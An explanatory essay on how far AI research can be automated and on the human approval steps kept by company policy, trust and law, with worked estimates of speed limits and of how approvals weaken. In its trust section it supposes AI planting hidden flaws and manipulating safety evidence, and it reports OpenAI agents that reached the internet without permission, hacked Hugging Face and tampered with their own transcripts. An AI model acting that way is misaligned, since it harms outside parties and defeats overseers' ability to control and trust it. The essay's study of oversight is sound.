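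Epoch AI's rating scale distinguishes degrees of automation. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Anthropic's 26% figure seems closest to level 4 or above.

Averaging the ratings doesn't give the automated share. If all sixty tasks were at level 4, the average would be 80% of the maximum, yet a person would still be involved in every task. Epoch AI's first ratings are also its own subjective judgements. To calculate f, companies would have to include the hours each task took before AI with the ratings, and someone would have to check the ratings against real work.

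Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report information such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Otherwise the public depends on what each company chooses to publish. Anthropic has said it plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor its figures.

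### Why the trend can't simply be extended to 100%

Benjamin Todd, whose forecast Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. His forecast may be right, but very different ones also fit the published start and end points. Each curve below passes through both points, 1% in March and 26% in August.

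| Shape of the curve | Share in October 2026 | Reaches 90% | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles at a constant rate | 96% | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| S-curve rising to 100% | 59% | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| Same number of points each month | 36% | September 2027 | November 2027 |
| S-curve levelling off at 80% | 54% | Never | Never |

METR's findings already rule out the first row. The two S-curves are only five points apart in October, a difference too small to detect in a figure that depends so much on how a company sorts its work. One reaches almost complete automation within six months, while the other leaves people leading a fifth of the work indefinitely. More monthly figures would distinguish them only once AI's share was well past half.

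There is also a reason to expect automation to slow. Companies hand over the easiest and safest work first, so the 26% that Claude led in August is not a random sample of research, and its success there is weak evidence about harder or riskier tasks. Epoch AI also warns that future systems might improve AI in ways that don't resemble today's research, in which case the share of today's tasks that AI can do would be the wrong thing to track.

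Anthropic could report 100% without full automation, because its measure counts work as Claude's even when people supervise it at a high level. Someone could still be setting every goal and checking every important result. The Amdahl ceiling would depend on how many hours that supervision took, which the percentage doesn't measure.

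## Human approval steps kept by policy, trust or law

Some research decisions may still need a person's approval after AI can make them just as well. The approval may be required by a company's own rules or by law, or kept because people can't verify the AI's work or its motives. Improving the models automates other remaining tasks, but doesn't by itself remove these approvals. A board can change a company rule in a single meeting, but people need evidence before they trust the AI, and changing a law requires a legislature to act.

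### Company rules

Developers have the most reason to keep approvals for decisions that are large or hard to reverse, such as starting a big training run, using a new model more widely inside the company, or releasing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with published safety policies. These policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which can include the ability to automate AI research.

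Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, has a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer and the CEO also approve a risk report every three to six months and decide whether its assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report too if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

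The policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the second condition. Cotra thought METR's assessment showed that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

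Research can continue after the threshold is met, though outside reviewers must then examine any risk report with important redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days, but they have no veto. The company has promised to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risks but Anthropic has yet to match their precautions. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

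Some scrutiny also comes after the decision. If Anthropic starts using a risky new model internally between reports, it has to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. That may make staff more careful, but it doesn't delay any research.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* sets rules for models. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that its overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control of AI, and that it forbids models to evade human oversight. According to THE Journal (September 2026), in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model trained to follow the code should stop when it lacks a required approval, but the company still has to decide where to require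 one. The code is a draft that Microsoft hasn't used in training. The company plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

### Trust

A company might keep a person in charge of a decision even if an AI would make fewer mistakes, because the AI's rare failures could be much worse. Suppose a person makes a mistake in 3% of decisions about training runs, an AI makes one in 1%, and each mistake delays the work by a week. Suppose there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance per decision that the AI deliberately plants a flaw that takes 1,000 weeks to fix. The expected delay per decision is then 0.11 weeks with the AI and 0.03 weeks with the person.

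A good record can reduce this worry, but only slowly. To be 95% confident that the chance of a planted flaw is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 decisions without one. An AI that makes 1,000 small decisions a day could build that record in a month, but for a decision that comes up ten times a year, it would take 3,000 years. Approvals based on trust should therefore disappear first for routine work and last for rare, expensive decisions, unless researchers find a way to check an AI's motives directly.

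The short record is less reassuring than it seems, because a decision with a hidden flaw counts as clean until someone finds the flaw. An AI might also behave well until the stakes are high enough. Anthropic acknowledges that AI used widely inside an AI company could manipulate both the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. By the time AI can automate research, it may also be doing much of the analysis behind the risk reports that people approve.

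This concern has already arisen in practice at OpenAI. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of the company's internal agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. They were skilled enough for their task, but nobody could safely assume that they would stick to it or that the transcripts were accurate.

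Approval also means little if the approver lacks good evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses the principle that no AI should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval, but says it is still unclear what would make that approval meaningful. One of its recommendations is that developers thoroughly understand how their models are trained and tested, even as AI takes over that work.

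### Law

Existing laws rarely require anyone to approve research inside an AI company. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI. These laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Chan and colleagues argue that current reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research adequately or don't specify what companies should measure.

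The EU AI Act's human-oversight duties barely apply to AI research. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, interpret their output and stop them. The high-risk uses are in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and product safety, and don't include AI research. The oversight duties have also not taken effect yet. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Its separate duties for general-purpose models usually depend on a company placing the model on the market, so it is unclear how far they cover models used only in-house.

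Three bills before the US Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Whose approval it requires | Effect on research inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | In force, voluntary | Senior staff, sometimes the board and trust | Direct |
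| Microsoft's code | Draft | Depends on where the company requires approval | Only through how models behave |
| State laws | Passed | Nobody's for ordinary research | Mostly reporting |
| EU human-oversight duties | Not yet in effect | Varies with the high-risk use | Hardly any |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Could require human oversight at levels set by government | Direct |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The regulator's, before release | Mostly indirect |
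| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No binding federal safety standards | Mostly indirect |

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast capabilities or the inputs to research grow, and could require "meaningful human oversight" at specified levels. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Act is the only measure in the table that could legally require people to stay involved after a company no longer wanted them.

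The MONITOR Act would require approval to release a model but not to use it for research, so a developer waiting for a licence could go on using the model to build the next one. The company would lose revenue and customer feedback while it waited, but its internal models might move further ahead of its public ones. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations asked the Senate in an open letter for more examination of models before internal use as well as before release, because AI models had recently escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. ARI's own blueprint would let the government go to court to block a model's internal use or its development.

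Reporting rules don't delay research either. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and created a public register of developers. These measures would help outsiders see what was happening without making researchers wait for permission.

### Why waiting matters more than effort

An approval that takes someone ten minutes can delay research for much longer. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, including one day waiting for a manager to approve the next experiment. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the cycle would still take a day, so research could go at most ten times as fast.

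Counting only the manager's effort gives a much higher limit. Ten minutes is about 0.2% of ten eight-hour days, so Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 480 times. The lower limit is the right one here because the next experiment can't begin until the request comes back. The automated share, f, is based on hours of human work, so it can be very close to 100% while approvals still limit the speed of research.

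Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, including one day of waiting for human approval. If AI does the other nine days' work 100 times as fast as people, it works for about two hours in each cycle and then waits 24 hours.

The limit applies to a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. If a company has ten independent projects, AI can work on the other nine while one waits for approval, so the wait reduces total output much less. But each project still moves at most ten times as fast as before, and an important line of research may be a single long chain.

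Waits for approval can also grow when each review takes no longer than before. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour per request on average. In the simplest standard model of a queue, a request takes two hours from arrival to decision if the reviewer is busy half the time, ten hours at 90% and 100 hours at 99%. Only 10% more requests would move the reviewer from 90% to 99% busy. If AI multiplies the number of experiments by ten, the company will have to hire more reviewers or ask for fewer approvals.

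### How companies thin out approvals

A company can spend less time waiting for approval without formally removing people from the process. In the ten-day example, approving ten cycles at once means waiting one day for every ten cycles, which raises the maximum speedup from 10 to 100.

| Approval rule | Average wait per cycle | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Every cycle, after a one-day wait | 1 day | 10 |
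| Ten cycles at once | 0.1 days | 100 |
| Every cycle, within an hour | 0.04 days | 240 |
| A random one in 20 | 0.05 days | 200 |
| One goal covering 100 cycles | 0.01 days | 1,000 |

Reviewing experiments in batches works well when they are separate, because the reviewer can compare them side by side. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the reviewer either approves a plan whose later steps are still vague or reviews all the experiments afterwards, when a mistake in the first may have affected the rest.

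Sampling catches frequent faults but usually misses rare ones. If reviewers check one cycle in 20, a single dangerous change has a 95% chance of getting through. If the AI makes the same kind of dangerous change 45 times, reviewers have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. A company that can identify the riskiest requests can improve the odds by always checking them.

Approving only the goal removes the most waiting but also gives up the most control. A person might tell the AI to halve the cost of a training method within a fixed computing budget, then review the result. Much of the work Claude now completes with only high-level supervision probably looks something like this.

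Anthropic's policy already contains several of these methods. The company expects to analyse similar models together, and doesn't publish a full risk report for each release. It also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour and training data that conflicts with the company's published principles. People could then investigate the cases the AI flagged instead of approving every step, but they would depend on the AI to flag problems.

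Faster research can weaken approval steps even if nobody changes the rules. If research ran at ten times the human pace, a risk report every six months would cover what would now be five years' worth of progress. Anthropic also has to publish an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, but at that pace ten months' worth of progress would happen in those 30 days.

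### Whether approvals would last days or years

When Kokotajlo said the final handover would take about a day, he assumed that nobody would deliberately slow it. Anyone who agrees with him about the pressure to automate would expect a company to drop an approval soon after it became the main delay. There is some support for this, because the incentive to drop an approval is greatest when people do little of the other work. In the ten-day cycle, removing the one-day wait makes research only 11% faster if people do the rest of the work. If AI does the rest 100 times as fast, removing the wait makes research 12 times as fast.

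A commenter who disagreed with Kokotajlo in 2023 used conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, as a counterexample. Computers already record the new owner and move the money. The remaining work is mainly checking identities and reading documents for problems, which the commenter thought existing AI could reasonably do. But the commenter questioned whether any firm of solicitors had replaced all its staff. The commenter guessed that a job is automated about ten years, give or take five, after AI can do it with reasonable accuracy, because the people who would be replaced resist. The commenter also thought that even a willing company would need at least six months to comply with the law in most countries.

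The example is good evidence that being able to automate a task isn't enough to remove people from it, particularly where clients want someone to be responsible for a costly mistake. In England and Wales, the law also reserves part of conveyancing for authorised professionals. The example is weaker evidence about AI developers, because they have already handed over much of their work, write their own software and can stop asking for an approval without laying anyone off. A solicitor's firm also doesn't fall years behind its rivals by keeping a human signature, as an AI developer might.

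Anthropic's record doesn't fit either timetable neatly. In its first safety policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise 29 months later, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive questioned making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused while careless ones set the pace, hadn't arisen yet. So competition weakened the commitment before the company had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

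After that rewrite, Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months, which shows how quickly a company can change its own rules. In April it added scrutiny by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But in July it narrowed guaranteed access to fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200 employees.

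Competition is likely to grow. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) predicts that AI's ability to improve itself will put more pressure on both companies and countries. Company rules that cause long waits are therefore likely to weaken within weeks or months of becoming the main bottleneck, unless every serious competitor faces the same ones. Approvals based on trust should last longer, since a company that can't verify its AI's work has its own reasons to be careful. Legal requirements should last longest, but they may arrive too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which means mid-2028 at the earliest, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress.

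### Keeping approvals as a brake

Some people want to keep human approvals because approvals slow research down. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to begin within the United States. It argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

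Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on people's choices, including whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, and delaying them is the most obvious drawback of slowing AI development. If a cure takes two years longer to find, people it could have saved will die in the meantime.

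A second drawback, according to Chan and colleagues, is that governments could abuse the power to slow research. A badly designed system might let a government hold back every company except one it favoured. Slowing only some developers also gives an advantage to the rest, who may be less careful.

Requiring sign-off is a crude way to limit the speed of research. If AI did its part of the ten-day cycle 100 times as fast as humans, approval would have to take 4.9 days out of every five to hold the cycle to twice the human pace. Reviewers would have time to examine the work properly, but the AI would spend 98% of its time waiting or doing something else. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on computing power or on how fast capabilities grow, which could slow research without stopping it at every step. Those limits would be harder to define, however, and regulators would need a reliable measure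 of capability.

The government could instead keep only a power to stop research in an emergency. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would include such a power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would make developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. An emergency power would barely slow research until someone used it, whereas an approval step stops research until someone allows it to continue. If officials took two weeks to agree that a model was dangerous, a company working at ten times the human pace would meanwhile make as much progress as humans would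 in 20 weeks.
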